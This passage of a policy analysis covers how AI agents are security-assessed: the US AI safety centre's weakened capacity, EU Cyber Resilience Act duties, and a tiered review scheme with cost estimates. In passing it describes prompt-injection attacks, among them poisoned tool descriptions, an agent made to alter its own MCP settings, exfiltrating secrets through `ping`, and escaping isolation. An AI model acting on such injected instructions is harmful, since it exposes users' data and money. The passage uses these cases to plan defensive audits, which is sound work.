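The American centre's capacity is in doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that its director resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director became acting head. The centre still takes part in joint work, including October's guidance on agent incidents.

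The centre's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the centre, part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This does not show that anyone has changed a result, but a company choosing between two agents might trust the centre's findings less if it thought the White House favoured one of the developers.

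Congress could make the centre more stable. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget decision.

### Testing a model and assessing an agent

Government institutes are best known for testing models before release. This uses a small staff efficiently, because one result can inform everyone who builds on the model. But these tests cover only part of a deployed agent's security. Suppose an institute finds that a model follows 2% of planted instructions. The travel planner's developer can then expect some attacks to get through, but still has to find out whether the host would let the model email a passport scan.

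Much of the recent American government work also concerns models rather than deployed agents. Scale AI's DualChem benchmark, published through a partnership with CAISSI, helps agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, Bennet (2026) reports that a new NIST testing programme begins with models for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

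To assess deployed agents, an institute would need access to private systems, permission to attack them and far more people. If 100 testers each spent 1,500 hours a year on reviews, and each review took 20 hours, they could assess 7,500 agents a year, or 0.25% of the 3 million that Gravitee says corporations run. An institute could have more effect by testing widely used models and giving new attacks to private auditors to use on individual deployments.

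### What EU law requires in December 2026

Once the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, public authorities will be able to make manufacturers of connected hardware and software fix products that do not meet its security requirements, or withdraw them from the market. Most assessors lack this power. The act entered into force in December 2024, but most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. So far, manufacturers have had to meet only its reporting duties, which began on 11 September 2026.

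Suppose the maker of a travel planner app learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that criminals are exploiting a flaw in it. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, the company must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for a severe security incident, but the final report is due a month later.

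The company files its reports on a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The platform is live (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Each report goes to ENISA and to a national incident response team, which shares it with the teams in other countries where the app is available. The company must also tell affected users.

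These duties apply even to old products their makers no longer support, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains. But they cover far fewer flaws than researchers find, because a flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The WhatsApp demonstration would not qualify, because researchers carried it out. Companies also cannot report attacks they don't notice, and they are likely to miss attacks when MCP servers keep few logs.

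The reporting duties also do not require anyone to fix a flaw. If no corrective measure becomes available, the 14-day deadline never starts. The act's duty to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years, begins only in December 2027.

The duty to report severe incidents may also cover some cases in which an agent causes harm without an attacker. The early warning has to state whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious cause, so the duty evidently does not depend on malice. But the incident must affect the security of the product, so an agent booking the wrong flight would not qualify.

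Recent changes to EU law have not altered these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and two other laws in July, but not the Cyber Resilience Act. In October, member state governments agreed a position in favour of simpler cyber reporting rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position is not yet law, and the business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Parliament paused its negotiations on the package after a split in its largest political group.

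### Which agents the act reaches

From December 2027, a manufacturer must show that its product meets the act's security requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Most products are in the lowest-risk category, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and their manufacturers can do the assessment themselves. The rules are stricter for "important" products, which the act divides into Class I and Class II. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes these categories and mentions AI agents once, under browsers.

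| Product | Does the act cover it? | Who assesses it from December 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner installed as an app | Yes | Its maker |
| Travel planner used only through a website | Generally no | Nobody under this act |
| Browser with a built-in AI agent | Yes, Class I | Its maker if it applies approved standards, otherwise an outside body |
| AI agent sold as a browser extension | Yes, probably in the lowest category | Its maker |
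| Voice assistant for a smart home | Yes, Class I | As for the browser |
| Container software that isolates agents | Yes, Class II | An outside body, in most cases |
| Free calendar server from one unpaid developer | No | Nobody under this act |

The categories do not closely match what an agent can do. Researchers made Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, read a user's email, yet it would probably face a lighter assessment than a browser with a similar agent built in. A company that sells a coding agent can probably assess the agent in-house, while an outside body checks the container the agent runs in.

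The largest gap is remote software. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the act covers software that users run themselves, but usually not software that they only reach over the internet. It does cover remote processing that an installed product needs, if the product's maker is responsible for the design of that processing. The travel planner's own servers would therefore be covered, but an independent airline's MCP server probably would not.

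Individuals who give away open-source software are also exempt. This addresses the concern of the app developers' association ACT that rules could overwhelm small developers, but it also means that no manufacturer is responsible for the calendar server. A company that builds the server into a paid product has to check it with due care. Foundations that support open-source projects, which may include the Agentic AI Foundation, have lighter duties than manufacturers, such as having a policy for handling vulnerabilities. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page, these foundations will use the platform once their reporting duties apply.

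The act could also help registries and joint audits. A business that distributes a product in the EU will have to check that it carries the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU rules. If the distributor has reason to think the product doesn't meet them, it must stop supplying it. A registry that sells servers might count as a distributor, but it is less clear whether one that only links to GitHub would. The Commission may also set up voluntary programmes to certify the security of open-source software. Manufacturers could then share the cost of one audit instead of each checking the same component.

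### When an update needs a new assessment

The act treats a "substantially modified" product as a new one, which needs a new conformity assessment. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says an update may count as a substantial modification if it introduces risks the manufacturer had not foreseen, for example by changing how data flows or adding an interface that outsiders can reach. Giving the travel planner a payment tool would probably qualify. Replacing its model with a newer one is harder to classify, because the product's purpose stays the same and its resistance to attack may get better or worse.

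Manufacturers need not repeat tests on parts that a change does not affect. This saves a lot of work for ordinary software, but changing an agent's model can affect almost every prompt injection result. Manufacturers must also test their products regularly throughout the support period. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance says that manufacturers should review whether new threats require new tests, and that mechanically repeating the same ones is not enough. This suits agents, since a fixed list of attacks soon goes out of date.

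The rules could create more demand for assessments than the approved outside bodies can meet. Addleshaw Goddard already advises companies to book early because capacity is limited. Products sold before December 2027 are generally exempt from the assessment rules until their makers substantially modify them. This spreads out the work but leaves many existing agents without a formal assessment.

### Should review be compulsory?

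The United States relies mainly on voluntary guidance for agents, and most trade associations want to keep it that way. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, those that asked NIST for voluntary guidance include the software association BSA, the wireless association CTIA and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA). The CTA cited annual revenue of $450 billion to $650 billion by 2030. Revenue on that scale is a good reason to avoid pointless delays, but the figure is not evidence that compulsory review would reduce it. Many respondents told NIST that security worries are slowing the adoption of agents, so credible reviews might increase it.

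The Future of Life Institute wants compulsory incident reporting for agents above a certain capability or scale, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about their failures. But it thinks some improvements need no new law. It argues that clear liability would do most to change companies' behaviour, and that existing laws on negligence, consumer protection and computer fraud already make developers and deployers liable for harm. It also wants the federal government to set minimum security requirements for the agents it buys. These would not apply to other agents, but a company selling to both public and private customers may build one version that meets them.

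The case for compulsory reporting is stronger than the case for compulsory outside review of every agent. Reports take little work, and nobody can measure how dangerous agents are without better records. Outside review needs specialists, and there may not be enough of them. A law that required such review even for weather tools would leave them less time to review agents that move money.

### New institutions and who pays for them

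People disagree less about which institutions should be responsible than about whether assessments should be compulsory. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft want NIST to extend its existing frameworks, as does the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The Future of Life Institute asks for the same, though it thinks those frameworks have serious gaps, including how to detect harmful behaviour that arises only when many agents interact. It also wants a dedicated team for agent incidents, either inside CISA or in partnership with an industry group such as the Agentic AI Foundation. Such a team seems better than a new agency, which would have to recruit the same scarce specialists and build relationships that CISA already has.

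Funding is a harder choice. A publicly funded assessor does not depend on clients, but CAISSI's troubles show that a public institute can quickly lose its leaders and independence. Industry funding can grow with the number of agents, though companies may try to influence what the assessors examine. A shared fund reduces that influence if the companies that pay into it do not choose the auditor. Such a fund would suit reviews of the development kits, while each company could pay for reviews of its own deployment. Public money is most useful for work that few companies will pay for, such as publishing attack methods or testing popular software that earns its developer nothing.

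### A tiered scheme for three agents

The Future of Life Institute proposes basing the depth of an assessment on an agent's autonomy, its authority, the harm it could cause and the setting it works in. The table applies this to three agents, with illustrative assessment hours based on the range of audits now on sale.

| | Weather lookup | Coding agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Read public forecasts | Edit files, run commands and install software | Pay invoices from a company's account |
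| Who assesses it | The developer, with a registry's scan | An outside auditor for the product, and the deploying company for its settings | An outside auditor, whose report the company's bank or regulator can request |
| Time per year | 1 hour | 20 hours | 150 hours |
| Main tests | Tool descriptions and permissions | Hidden instructions in code and web pages, and attempts to escape isolation | Adaptive attacks, and attempts to get around payment limits |
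| Changes that require another review | Access to private data, or any tool that can send or change something | A new model, a new command that runs without approval, or wider network access | A new model or tool, a higher limit, or a change to the rules on approved payees |

The weather lookup belongs in the lowest tier only if it runs alone. If a user connects it to an agent that can read and send email, a poisoned tool description could lead the model to misuse the email tools. The tier should apply to the whole combination. The host could assign the tier automatically by checking whether any connected tool can read private data, send messages, spend money or run commands. This would make it harder for a company to avoid a review by describing a risky agent as a simple one.

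For the coding agent, the auditor should spend most of the 20 hours on the limits around the model. The auditor would try to make the agent change its own MCP settings, as the Windsurf attack did, or send out secrets through a harmless-looking command such as `ping`. The deploying company would then check that its engineers had not switched those limits off. If the model changed, the auditor would repeat the attack tests but not the review of the isolation software.

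The payments agent needs limits that ordinary software enforces, because testing the model alone would take too many attempts. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. To show with 95% confidence that attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time, a tester would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. Showing a rate below 0.001% would take about 300,000, and the results would still cover only the kinds of attack tried.

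A rule that blocks payments to unapproved accounts is much easier to check. A person should also approve large payments. Docusign gave NIST the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without such approval. In the EU, the form of the product will affect which rules apply. The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act covers when banking apps count as products, according to the law firm Noerr's *EU-Kommission konkretisiert den Cyber Resilience Act*. A payments agent used only through a website may fall outside the act.

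Suppose a company has 80 agents like the weather lookup, 15 coding agents and five payments agents. The yearly reviews would take 1,130 hours, less than one full-time reviewer works in a year. Reviewing all 100 at the highest level would take 15,000 hours, the work of ten reviewers.

Changes could easily double the smaller figure. If the company changes models four times a year, and each change requires 10 hours of tests for every coding agent and 40 for every payments agent, the retests add 1,400 hours a year. The company would then need about 1.7 reviewers, who would spend more than half their time retesting agents that had already passed.
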